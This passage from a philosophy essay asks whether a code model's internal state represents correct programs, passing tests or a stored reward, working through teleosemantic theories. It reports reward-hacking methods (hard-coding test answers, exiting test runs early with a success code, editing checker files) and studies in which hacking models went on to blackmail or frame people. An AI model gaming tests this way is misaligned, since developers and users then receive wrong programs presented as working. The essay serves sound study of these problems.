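This last point matters for code because it separates two of the disputes about S. One is whether S represents that a program would pass or that it is correct. The same program can have both properties, so this dispute is about which property of a single thing S represents. The other is whether S represents the number stored in the register or the program's correctness. The number and the program are different things, so this is a distality problem in Garson's sense. A theory could solve the distality problem, as Neander's first clause seems to, and still leave open whether S represents passing or correctness.

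Schulte (2022) replies in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that Garson's criticisms miss their target. He also argues that the Dretskean alternative fails, partly because of what he calls "the problem of changing response functions". Code models seem to face a similar problem. Every update can change which programs activate S, so if the function of S depended on its current triggers, its content could change with each of thousands of training steps. Garson would say that the function stays the same throughout, because S's function is to respond to whatever training recruits. But training recruits whatever goes with a stored 1, and under that description the register is again a candidate for what S represents.

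## Answers from what explains success

A frog that snaps gets a meal only if there is food in front of it, whatever made it snap. Some philosophers therefore define a state's content by what must be true for the resulting action to succeed, rather than by what triggers the state. For S, the action is submitting the program. A condition for success doesn't have to affect the model beforehand, so S could again represent the checker's report or the number in the register, even though both come after S. But S's content then depends on what counts as success, and a wrong program that passes its tests succeeds only if the standard is passing the tests rather than being correct.

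### What the user of a state needs

On Millikan's theory, every representation has a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which acts on it. A beaver that senses danger splashes its tail on the water, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so the splash means that there is danger at that place and time. In general, a state's content is the condition that explains how its consumers performed their function on the past occasions that led selection to preserve them. Millikan calls this explanation *Normal*, with a capital letter to show that it concerns those successful occasions, which may have been rare. The consumer of the frog's state is the mechanism that moves the tongue. This mechanism fed ancestral frogs when food was within reach, so for Millikan the state means "frog food". Neander holds that it means "small, dark, moving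 thing".

In a code model, the producer might be whatever part of the network assesses the program, and the consumer whatever part leads the model to submit it instead of working on it further. Millikan's theory requires only that S occurred with the condition often enough for the consumer to benefit, whereas Dretske's strict definition of indication requires S to guarantee the condition. Millikan's theory also excludes superficial features of the text, such as tidy variable names, from what S represents, because they might trigger S but never made a program pass.

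Suppose an internal state S preceded 100 programs that passed their tests. Of these, 95 passed because they were correct, and five passed because they returned stored answers that matched the tests. Millikan describes a Normal explanation as a "preponderant" one, so S could still represent correctness despite a few exceptions. S would then have been false before each of the five hard-coded programs, even though they passed.

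Another part of Millikan's definition favours test content. In a passage Martínez quotes, she asks for conditions that are "uniform over as large a number of historical cases as possible". The programs returned the required outputs in all 100 cases but were correct in only 95. One could object that returning the required outputs is the same thing as passing, so it cannot explain passing. Whether the objection works depends on the consumer's function. If that function is to earn a stored 1, returning the required outputs does explain how the consumer succeeded. If it is to hand over a program that passes, the case is like the frog's. The frog catches food only if there is food there, and the model hands over a passing program only if the program would pass. If the function is to hand over a correct program, the same reasoning gives S correctness content.

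The first standard objection to Millikan is that her theory counts background conditions as part of what a state represents. Ancestral frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to benefit from snapping, but the frog's state surely doesn't represent the oxygen level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply on Millikan's behalf, which is that content includes only conditions specific to the state. It leaves out whatever the consumer also needs, or would Normally have, when the state is absent. On this reply, S does not represent that the checker is working, because the model also needed a working checker, and had one, when S was absent and it went back to improve its program. The reply doesn't rule out that S represents "the checker will report success", because reports of success are more common after S.

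The other objection is that the theory makes contents too specific. A frog gains nothing from an infected fly, or from any fly if a crow is standing nearby, so its state should apparently mean "food that is not infected, with no crow nearby". Likewise, S should apparently mean "the program is correct, and the tests are not faulty", since a correct program earns nothing if a test demands something the request never mentioned. Millikan replies that the producer must also have the function of making states that match the condition, so it must be sensitive to signs of that condition. Frogs see no signs of infection, and a model that cannot see its tests usually has no sign that one is faulty.

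Martínez uses the male hoverfly to argue that this reply fails. The fly darts after moving shadows, which are often cast by females, but it benefits only if the female is fertile. Although it can't tell fertile females from infertile ones, a fertile female is more likely to be nearby when its detector fires than when it doesn't, because most females are fertile. The same arithmetic applies to code. Suppose that half of a model's programs are correct, that 80% of those following S are correct, and that the tests are sound for 90% of tasks, whatever the model writes. S then raises the probability that the program is correct and the tests are sound from 45% to 72%, even though S carries no information about whether the tests are sound.

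Millikan would instead compare only correct programs. Among these, the tests are sound 90% of the time with or without S, so S carries no information about their soundness. Martínez sees no principled reason to prefer this comparison. He also reports that Millikan suggested she could accept "fertile female" without going further. He replies that the same reasoning also leads to "fertile female that won't be eaten before it reproduces".

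Training can weaken Millikan's reply further. If hidden tests often require something predictable, such as error messages worded like those elsewhere in the project, a model can learn to anticipate it. S would then become sensitive to whether a program meets requirements that the request leaves out, and the reply would no longer exclude those requirements from S's content. "Correct, and meets the tests' extra requirements" is close to "would pass", so on Millikan's theory, the more a model learns about its tests, the harder it is to defend the claim that S represents correctness.

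### The kimu and the snorf

In 1992, the philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers escape them without ever noticing them, and the mutation spreads. Since climbing helped only by taking the kimu away from the snorf, Millikan's theory implies that B means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski thinks it obviously means "red". A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them.

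A stored 1 plays the same role for the model as safety from the snorf does for the kimu. It explains why training strengthened S, but the model never detects it. The counterpart to red is whatever triggers S, perhaps a match between the steps of the program and the parts of the request. So anyone who accepts that the kimu represent the absence of snorf can't deny that S has register content just because the model has no access to the register.

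Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She points out that a tortoise could not otherwise represent food, because nutritional value is invisible. Price defends her by arguing that content should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible responses to Price. A desire to see red may be reason enough, and cognitive science may ascribe contents for some purpose other than finding good reasons for behaviour.

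Price's standard seems to count against register content. Survival gives a kimu a reason to do almost anything, but a stored 1 gives a model a reason to submit a program only if the model already wants a 1 to be stored. "The program is correct" sounds like a better reason, but it sounds better to us because we know what people want programs for. If we explain S by its history, we can't assume that the model wants the same thing.

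Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, suspects that people who share Pietroski's intuition are adding to the story by imagining that the kimu have general-purpose vision, which could also help them find apples or avoid blood. A state with all those uses would represent whatever made them all succeed, which could well be redness. But if B only sends the kimu away from the snorf, it seems natural enough to say that B represents safety from the snorf.

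So it matters how many uses S has. Suppose the median function is part of a larger program, and S affects whether the model calls the function elsewhere, whether it tells the user that the function is finished, and where it looks when something breaks. Calls elsewhere succeed only if the function can handle the lists it receives there, including those of even length. The function's being correct would help all these actions succeed, while returning 2, 5 and 8 on three test lists would not be enough. This is a good argument that S represents correctness in a model that uses S widely. The main weakness is that training also uses tests to score the other actions, so the same successes would be explained if S represented "the function will work wherever a test reaches it".

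### Beliefs that depend on desires

The idea that success determines content is older than teleosemantics. Frank Ramsey proposed a version in 1927, and J. T. Whyte developed it in 1990. According to *success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. Suppose someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so that is what the belief represents.

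If S is a belief, it leads to submission only in combination with a desire. If the desire is for a stored 1, S is true when the program will earn one. If it is for a program that passes, S is true when the program would pass, and if it is for a correct program, S is true when the program is correct. We can therefore use success semantics to work out what S represents only once we know what the model wants. Ramsey could rely on our everyday understanding of what people want, but we have no agreed understanding of this kind for code models.

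Papineau fills this gap with functions, taking a desire's content to be the effect for which selection or learning favoured it. But a desire for food typically leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and finally to greater fitness, and all of these seem to be its purpose. A code model's desire would likewise lead to a correct program, a pass, a report of success and a stored 1. Any indeterminacy in the desire's content carries over to the content of the belief.

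Papineau stops the chain of effects with Neander's notion of a *specific function*. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single part. The heart pumps blood, which circulates oxygen, which keeps the animal alive. If the lungs fail and the blood carries no oxygen, the heart has still done what it is supposed to do, so its specific function is only to pump. Likewise, the specific function of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch flying insects, because the system hasn't malfunctioned if the frog then fails to swallow or digest them. Papineau once considered the content of the frog's state indeterminate, but on these grounds he now holds that it represents a flying insect.

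Applied to code, this seems to exclude register and checker content. If a program passes but a fault sets the register to 0 or the checker crashes, the model has still done its job. Excluding test content is harder. When a correct program fails because a test wrongly requires 7 for [9, 7, 8], we naturally blame the test, which suggests that the model's job was to write a correct program. But when `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` passes, we can blame the model only if we have already decided that its job was to be correct and not just to pass. The comparison with the heart also fails here, because hearts kept animals alive by pumping, whereas two of the six rewarded programs in the earlier batch earned reward without being correct.

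The most immediate effect could also be too early in the causal chain. The frog moves its tongue before it catches anything, and the model outputs text before that text passes the tests or is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is controversial whether specific functions fully solve the problem even for desires.

Papineau has an answer for wrong programs that pass, provided they are rare. A thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. It gets its drink by luck, but its belief about the stream was still false. S could be false of the faulty median program in the same way. This answer is less convincing if test suites regularly omit awkward inputs, because programs that mishandle those inputs will then pass reliably rather than by luck.

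The word "guarantees" raises a further problem. Even a correct median function fails if its name isn't the one the tests call, so submitting it succeeds only if the model is also right about the name. In earlier work, Papineau's solution was to assign truth conditions to whole sets of beliefs and then compare the sets that share a member. The philosopher John Perry objected that even a set of true beliefs doesn't guarantee success, because success also depends on conditions about which the agent may have no beliefs. For code, one of these conditions is again that the checker works.

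### The outcome that feedback stabilises

The theory in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) starts from *task functions* and requires neither a separate consumer nor a desire. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions, and if some past process stabilised it. The process can be natural selection, learning from feedback or contribution to an organism's survival. Deliberate design can also give a system task functions, though Shea sets this aside when explaining where content originally comes from.

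Internal states get content by helping to achieve these outcomes. Shea imagines a simple machine that moves along a line to a charging point and stops there. One internal state correlates with the machine's distance from the charging point, and the machine uses that correlation to set its speed. The state therefore represents the distance. If interference makes the state inaccurate, the machine stops in the wrong place, and misrepresentation explains the failure. A state can also represent through a structural match, like that between a map and a landscape, instead of a correlation.

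The outcome that test rewards stabilise must be robust, which rules out returning 2, 5 and 8, because the model does this for only one request. Passes, reports of success, stored 1s and correct programs all remain possible, because the model produces them across thousands of tasks.

Shea adds that an outcome must contribute *directly* to stabilising the behaviour. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to stabilise the behaviour, but only getting the grape does so directly. Shea counts the grape as the outcome even though it has to produce a signal in the macaque's brain before the macaque can learn from it, so his requirement doesn't imply that only the stored 1 can count as the outcome in training. But when a rat learns to press a lever to stimulate its own reward centres, Shea says that stimulating them has become one of its task functions. By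 analogy, a model that had learned to overwrite the register would have the task function of setting it to 1, whereas one that earned its rewards by writing programs would not.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives another reason not to stop at the register. It treats reward as a syntactic structure that gets its meaning from preferences over behaviour. On this view, a stored 1 is like a word, and it matters because of the preference it expresses, such as a preference for programs that pass. However, the paper is about what reward functions can express, not what trained networks represent.

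A third example of Shea's supports checker content. A child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The clapping acquires the function of making the parent smile, not of being done well, even if the parent smiles only at good clapping. The checker's report is like the smile, except that the child sees the smile, while a model that writes one program and stops never receives the report.

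In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies Shea's idea to language models. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków but few people had heard the news, a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", because that would be the most likely next word. Williams argues that training on people's ratings can give a model a different task. If the raters favour helpful and honest answers, the meaning of an answer affects its rating, so training can stabilise answers that are appropriate and true.

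Each half of this argument suggests a different content for S. Williams says that training on prediction does not select against a false continuation of a text when it is the most likely one, because the training does not detect the error. Tests that use only odd-length lists likewise do not detect errors on even-length ones, which suggests that they stabilise passing. But raters also miss errors, and the reward usually comes from a network trained to imitate their judgements. Williams still holds that training on this reward can stabilise appropriate answers, because appropriateness helped to cause the ratings. Correctness similarly helps to cause passes. If imperfect ratings can stabilise true answers, it is hard to see why imperfect tests could not stabilise correct programs.

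Even if test rewards stabilise passing rather than correctness, S might not have content about the tests. Williams distinguishes a whole system's task from what its internal states represent. A model imitating someone who is bad at geography might first represent the real capital and then replace it with a likely mistake. Similarly, a code model could represent correctness in one state and the peculiarities of its tests in another, and use both to write programs that pass.

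### The property that explains the others

Millikan, Papineau and Shea hold that what S represents depends on a function, but rewarding a model for passing tests is compatible with several functions. Martínez and Artiga instead examine how the properties that S might represent are related to each other.

Martínez's imaginary creature, which grabs orange, round things, could evolve only because such things were often nutritious and the reproduction of peaches kept those properties together for generations. To work out what the creature's internal state represents, Martínez starts with the properties that explain why it has a detector for orange, round things. He then finds the mechanism that keeps those properties together and adds any others that the mechanism keeps with them. The state represents the resulting natural kind, in this case peaches. Larger mechanisms might maintain the same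 properties, so Martínez chooses the mechanism that adds the fewest others. For example, if the whole Earth were one self-regulating system, it would keep peaches together with a core of iron and nickel.

The recipe gives a strange result for S. The program's method of calculation explains why a right output on [3, 1, 2] occurs together with a right output on [9, 7, 8], but the checker and the training software explain why either occurs together with a stored 1. If the stored 1 is one of the starting properties, S will represent something like "a program that succeeds in this training set-up". Artiga similarly objects that the recipe doesn't rule out animals representing patterns of light on the retina. Artiga also doubts that everything we can represent is a natural kind of this sort. Redness may not be one, and correct programs don't seem to be one either, since no single mechanism produces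 both correct median functions and correct date parsers.

Artiga's own theory starts with the properties that Millikan's theory picks out, those that explain the consumer's success. It then takes the content to be the property that best explains why the others occur together. For example, honeybees collect water to cool their nests. For this to work, the substance has to be liquid and has to evaporate. Its being H₂O explains both, so the bees represent water. One measure of a good explanation is its *scope*, the number of other properties it helps to explain. Here is the count for a correct median function and the three odd-length tests.

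| Property | What it helps to explain | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| The program is correct | all three outputs, the report and the stored 1 | 5 |
| It returns 2 on [3, 1, 2] | the report and the stored 1 | 2 |
| It returns 5 on [5] | the report and the stored 1 | 2 |
| It returns 8 on [9, 7, 8] | the report and the stored 1 | 2 |
| The checker reports success | the stored 1 | 1 |
| The register holds 1 | none of the others | 0 |

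The strongest case for correctness content is that correctness explains why a program passes many separate tests. Passing them all for no common reason would be a remarkable coincidence. If a wrong program had an even chance of passing each of 20 tests, independently of the rest, it would pass all of them about once in a million attempts. We also don't need to settle whether the function of submitting is to earn a stored 1 or to hand over a program that passes. In either case, correctness can explain why the properties behind a submission's success occur together.

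When a real wrong program passes its tests, the passes also have a common explanation. The property "correct for lists of odd length" explains the three outputs, the report and the stored 1 just as well as "correct" does, and it is also true of the faulty program. Tests that cover more kinds of input help, because a rival property then has to make exceptions for exactly the inputs the tests miss, which makes it a more contrived explanation of the passes.

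A more technical difficulty is that Artiga's theory chooses only among properties that must appear in the least detailed explanation of the consumer's success. One could explain a stored 1 by saying that the program returned the required outputs, without mentioning correctness. A defender of correctness can reply that this doesn't explain why the outputs match the requirements. That seems right, but the least detailed explanation doesn't have to include that detail.

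Shea objects to the whole approach with another example about a frog. This frog lives in a rainforest and spawns in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants, and it finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants. The presence of a pitcher plant best explains why that look, that smell and a pool occur together, but Shea thinks the frog represents the water. If it spawned in a pool somewhere else, it would not have failed at anything. Correctness is like the pitcher plant and passing is like the pool, so a hard-coded program that earns a 1 hasn't failed by the standard of the reward. This is a serious objection for anyone who thinks the function of submission is to get a pass. Someone who thinks its function is to hand over correct programs can accept Shea's verdict on the frog and still say that the hard-coded program failed.

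The case for correctness also weakens as more of the rewarded passes come from hacks. Artiga considers dragonflies that eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why some prey is small and nutritious, but being an aphid explains this equally well for other prey. The dragonfly's state then means "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper" and so on, which "bug" roughly translates. Hard-coding is like a second kind of prey. Stored answers explain the three outputs, the report and the stored 1, so their scope is also five.

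If one rewarded pass in 100 is hard-coded, correctness still best explains why these properties generally occur together. If 40 in 100 are, "correct or hard-coded" is a better candidate for the content, and as the model learns more kinds of hack, "would pass" becomes the approximate translation, like "bug". Artiga sets no threshold between these cases. On versions of teleosemantics that count only recent selection, S could represent correctness early in training and stop representing it as the model learns more hacks.

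Tampering would move the content further towards the register. A program that ends the test run early with the exit code for success gets the report and the stored 1 without producing any of the three outputs. If most rewarded submissions did this, the outputs would no longer help explain why submitting succeeds. The main explanation left would be that the report leads to the stored 1, which would favour checker content.

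Even without any hacks, the argument does not extend to the user's intent. Someone who wanted the average of the two middle house prices and someone who wanted the price of an actual house could have sent the same request. The same program would have passed the same tests for the same reason, though it would have suited only one of them. People's intentions are at most a background condition, like the working checker. They may explain why requests and tests usually agree, since the same person often writes both with one aim in mind, but this is equally true when a program fails. Many training tasks, such as contest problems, also have no user who wants the program. Intent would explain passes better than correctness does only if the tests followed what users want even where it differs from what they asked for, and tests written from the request do not.

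## Concepts the model had before the tests, and the intentions of its designers

By the time a code model earns its first reward, it has already processed a great deal of text about medians, bugs, graders and disappointed users. Partly for this reason, Turner became less confident that models would not pursue reward. The frog, by contrast, had no concepts before selection built its visual system. The answers so far are based on the history of training on tests, which would be the right basis for the content of S if the model were like the frog.

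The first and longest stage of training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. In that text, programs often pass their tests without being correct. For example, a user reports that a function crashes on an empty list although all its tests pass, or a reviewer asks for another test because the existing ones miss lists of even length. A model could predict such text better if it had one state for correct programs and another for programs that would pass. Test rewards can put a model in the position of Fodor's frog, for which all flies were small dark things and all small dark things were flies, but the model has already seen passing and correctness differ in its pretraining text.

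This suggests an argument for distal content. Before any test reward, the model has a state that represents correctness. Programs it submits in that state tend to pass, so test rewards strengthen the link between the state and submission. The rewards change what the state leads the model to do, but not what it represents. The state therefore still represents correctness after these rewards, even though they don't favour correctness over passing.

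Even if all of this is right, the model could have a separate state for each of the five candidates, because the same text also discusses rewards, checkers, tests and users' intentions. Pretraining would then supply the contents of these states without settling which state the rewards strengthen most. That would still be progress, because we could ask which of the five states leads the model to submit, rather than which of five contents a single state has, and an experiment could in principle answer that.

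### Whether a model that meets only text can represent anything else

The argument needs the model's earlier states to be about what programs do, not just words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) proposes two conditions for this, both taken from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The final version (2026) keeps both conditions and holds that language models can meet them without images or bodies.

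The information comes from the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they have heard or read about it, and a language model is one step further removed. The function of the model's states is harder to establish. Coelho Mollo and Millière, like Williams, appeal mainly to training on people's ratings, which they think can select states for carrying information that helps produce true answers.

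This is a problem for the view that S got its content before the test rewards. If rating answers for truth can give a state a function, then rewarding programs for passing tests presumably can too. The view holds only if pretraining alone is enough to give S its content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively, in the paper and a later blog post, that learning to predict can be enough in domains with strict rules. A model trained on records of a board game only has to predict the next move, but tracking the pieces helps it do that. A state that tracks the board can therefore acquire the function of tracking the board. They do not discuss test rewards, but programming also has strict rules. Python's rules determine that `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. A model that can work this out will be better at predicting a printed output of 3, or a complaint about that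 output.

However, the two kinds of text favour different contents, because a printed output depends on what the program did and a complaint depends on what somebody noticed. A state that only helps to predict complaints might represent that readers will find no fault with the program. This content is a rival to correctness, much as passing the tests is, so pretraining has its own distality problem.

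Williams addresses the more basic objection that nothing in a text-only model could be about anything but text. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate one islander's replies. It can send a sensible message about coconuts, but it seems to have no way of representing a coconut. The objection has less force for code, because a program is itself text. The model is given the median function itself, though it may never be given the function running.

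Williams's response relies on *structural correspondence*, in which relations inside a system match relations outside it, as on a map. Shea's theory also allows this kind of correspondence. For example, some language models have similar patterns of activation for the names of similar colours. Such a match is not enough for representation, because almost any two structures correspond in some way. The model also has to use the correspondence in a way that explains its success. Even then, it might be using a correspondence with how people use colour words, and match the colours themselves only as a by-product.

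To separate these possibilities, Williams suggests altering a model's activations to match either the real structure or the word patterns more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. This works only where the two differ. For instance, text may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with its capital. Similarly, people sometimes label the faulty `sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]` as a median function. Only a state that matched the labels, rather than what programs return, would represent this code as correct.

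In a 2023 study that Williams describes, Chen and colleagues carried out part of such a test on geography. They altered two models' activations to point away from a city's real coordinates, and the models became worse at naming the city's country. But they did not make the comparison with word patterns.

In an experiment first released in 2023, Jin and Rinard looked for internal states that track a program as it runs. For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024), they trained a small model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed five starting grids and the five resulting grids, but none of the steps in between. They trained the model only to predict the next token. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new sets of grids were correct.

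Jin and Rinard then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's activations. These probes predicted the robot's position, the direction it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command. The best probe had an average accuracy of 82.3%. It could have reached this accuracy by extracting a record of the commands from the activations and computing their effects itself. To check, Jin and Rinard trained new probes to predict what would have happened if the commands had meant something else. These were less accurate, which suggests that the activations already reflected what the commands did.

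So predicting text can produce states that follow what a program does. But the experiment could not separate correctness from passing tests, because the request was itself a list of tests and a program counted as right if it produced the five required grids. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, research on models trained on board games has found states that both encode the board position and affect the models' outputs.

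Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, cites findings in larger language models, including activations associated with particular entities and emotions, as indirect evidence that models can refer to things. Rhee argues that reference involves a whole pattern of use, such as drawing distinctions, explaining relations and accepting corrections, rather than a single link between a word and an object. By that standard, there is good reason to think that a model represents correctness if it can explain why a program passes its tests but is still wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière caution that a model's contents may be "alien" and not match human concepts. Pretraining might produce a state that groups programs in a way we have no word for, and that matches neither "correct" nor "would pass".

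### Whether reinforcement keeps the old content

If the model starts test training with a state that represents correctness, it is like a bird that could already see red before it learned to peck at red pellets. The food changes what the bird does when it sees red, but it would be odd to conclude that the bird's state no longer represents red. Theories that base content on what a state responds to can explain why the content stays the same. Theories that base content on what the system using a state needs give less support to the claim that the model's state still represents correctness, because submitting a program is a new use with new conditions for success. If only recent selection counts, the state could lose its old function, as the penguin's flippers lost the function of flight.

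Even if the old content survives, S might not be the state that has it. Suppose the tests accept many wrong programs. Training could then change the model's correctness state until it also occurs before those programs. Or it could leave that state alone and make submission depend mostly on a different state, which represents passing. Similarly, a fruit picker who earns the same for unripe fruit may stop checking for ripeness, even though she still knows what "ripe" means.

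### The same rewards with different text

The gradient in the update formula depends on the prompt and the model's weights, and the argument from agreement relied on both staying the same. Several experiments have varied the prompt or the weights while keeping fixed the tests or the programs used for training.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code for checking the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or cheat by editing either file to make a wrong answer pass. Of eight models that went straight to reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then tried training the others first on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After reinforcement learning with the same test reward, two of these models cheated more than 96% of the time, although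 another still almost never did.

The examples may also have affected how the models cheated. A model trained on them nearly always rewrote the checking code, as some of the examples did, while a model that had learned to cheat from rewards alone changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The models differed in size, so this comparison is only suggestive. But the main result fits the idea that rewards amplify tendencies a model already has.

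Training on text that only describes cheating can also change how often a model cheats. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, trained models on invented documents about Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude often hacks its rewards in one set of documents and never does in the other, and neither set contained demonstrations of hacking. The largest model in one series hacked on 4.7% of a set of tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on the documents in which Claude hacks, and 3.5% after training on those in which it doesn't. More realistic later training removed most of the worst behaviour, though some smaller effects remained.

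In an additional experiment that comes closer to the question about S, Hu and colleagues took models that showed very little reasoning about reward and trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking. All the models came to hack more, but those that had earlier trained on the documents about a hacking Claude reasoned about getting reward substantially more often than the others. The environment reinforced hacking in all of them without giving them the same apparent motive.

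In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) compared documents with instructions. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that hacking was the way to earn reward. The instructions hinted at the loopholes, and the models that learned to use them hacked almost every time by the end of training. They then tested the models for wider misconduct, such as framing a colleague or blackmailing someone to prevent the use of a monitoring system. Their overall score is the average of ten measures, with higher scores meaning more misconduct.

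| What came with the test reward | Result after the model learned to hack |
|---|---|
| Nothing that excused hacking | Scores of 0.25 to 0.36 across runs |
| An instruction that hacking was acceptable in this case | Scores close to those of models that never learned to hack |
| About 56,000 earlier documents that presented hacking as acceptable | Scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs |

The documents had seemed to work, since the model trained on them described hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet the rewards then led to more misconduct in this model than in one trained without the documents. The documents had already caused some misconduct before the rewards, mainly on the blackmail test, but the gap remained when Jose and Stastny left that test out.

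However, training on documents could create an association the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to hack, it judged actions this way much more often, but neither the documents nor the rewards alone had this effect. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked hacking with misconduct, and that their documents were too few to override that link.

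If so, what a model learns from text can persist through reinforcement and affect what it learns from the rewards. The scores measure behaviour, though, not what any particular state represents. The experiment is also evidence against relying on a model to say what S means, since the model's favourable descriptions of hacking poorly predicted its behaviour after further training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested how instructions in training prompts affect the programs a model later writes. The researchers used imitation, not reinforcement learning, to train a small model on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and they kept the programs the same while varying the prompts. When the training prompts asked for code that would work only on the visible test, the model later hard-coded less in response to ordinary prompts and wrote more correct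 programs. With two of the four such instructions, it wrote more correct programs than before training, although it had imitated only hard-coded ones. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from changing the prompt.

The difference between representing that code passes the tests and representing that it is correct suggests an explanation. A program that returns stored answers for three lists is wrong if the request is for a median function, but right if the request is for code that works only on those three lists. With the added instruction, the program that passes is also correct, so a state that represents correctness can occur before the hard-coded program and still be accurate. Training should then not weaken the link between the state and correctness. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to hard-code when told to and never represented correctness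 at all.

Forbidding a hack is less effective. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four models with tests they could cheat, under instructions that ranged from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it. So neither the surrounding text nor the reward alone determines what a model learns. In these experiments, the reward strongly influenced what models did during training, and the text what they carried over to other situations.

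### What the designers meant

What S represents may also depend on what the developers who chose the tests intended. A fuel gauge that sticks at "full" is wrong about the fuel, even though it responds only to the position of a float, because its makers meant it to show how much fuel was left. Developers likewise use tests because they want correct programs, or programs that do what users want. If that purpose gives S its function, S is in error whenever a wrong program passes, no matter how often training has rewarded such programs.

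Shea allows that a system can get its tasks from design. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that AI systems are selected at least as much as other human artefacts, because making them involves many choices. But nobody designed S. Developers choose data, tests and an algorithm, usually without knowing which internal states will result, whereas the maker of a fuel gauge puts in the float to measure fuel.

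A defender could compare developers with a fruit grower who breeds from the trees with the sweetest apples, and so selects for certain genes without knowing which they are. The comparison is a good one, but the grower tastes the apples, while developers who look only at test results don't check whether the programs are correct. They are selecting for passing, whatever they hope for. In practice, many developers also read some of the programs, repair faulty tests and close loopholes, as the Qwen Team did. To that extent, their wish for correct programs affects which states survive.

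Another objection is that any meaning a state gets from its designers' intentions is borrowed. A stop sign means "stop" only because people treat it that way. If S means "correct" only because engineers wanted correct programs, the meaning seems to belong to the engineers. One commenter on the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière applies this objection to models in general, because people write the training text, set the targets and interpret the outputs.

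Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that how a state gets its content is a separate question from whether it has any. Most people's thoughts about uranium depend on what others have told them, but those thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them that way. Rhee more cautiously holds that any reference in language models derives from human practice. Either view would allow S to misrepresent.

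But the reply works better for text than for intentions. What people wrote about uranium affected the model's weights, whereas a developer's hope for correct programs may have no effect. Jose and Stastny used wrong tests on purpose, to study a model that hacks. If a company used the same tests by mistake, and the training was otherwise the same, the two models would be identical. Yet if designers' intentions fix content, hacking would be a success for one model and a failure for the other.

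Identical artefacts often differ in function. One metal disc may be a coin and another just like it a washer. It seems acceptable to say that the two models likewise differ in what they are *for*, but less convincing to say that their states represent different things, because the difference in their designers' intentions would not help explain what either model does or how it came to do it.

A laboratory's purposes can also conflict. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) created such a conflict in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow written principles, including one against ever gaming an evaluation, and then trained it on programming tasks that rewarded hacking. The same reward training raised the hacking rate of the original model, which had not been trained on the principles, from 3% to 38% on one set of impossible tasks. Models trained on the principles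 also learned to hack, and rewarding them for following the principles during the reward training did not reduce the hacking. If designers' purposes determine the content of S, it is unclear whether the written rule or the reward should count.

In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. For models trained on the principles, the reasoning before 92% of the harmful answers included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. This suggests that a model might keep the content of a rule but misapply it, much like the agent Mallen and Shlegeris describe, which keeps its goal but acquires a false belief about what the goal requires. However, the written reasoning may only be an excuse and not what produced the answer.

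Some conflicts between a developer's purposes can be resolved by ranking them. Developers reward passing tests in order to get correct programs, so if a test is faulty, the aim of getting correct programs should take priority. This works for mistakes, but a company may want high benchmark scores for their own sake as well as useful programs, or may permit hacking during training to prevent wider misconduct. Even a company with no such conflict may never have decided between following a request as written and giving users what they meant. Its intentions would then not determine what S represents in the house-price case.

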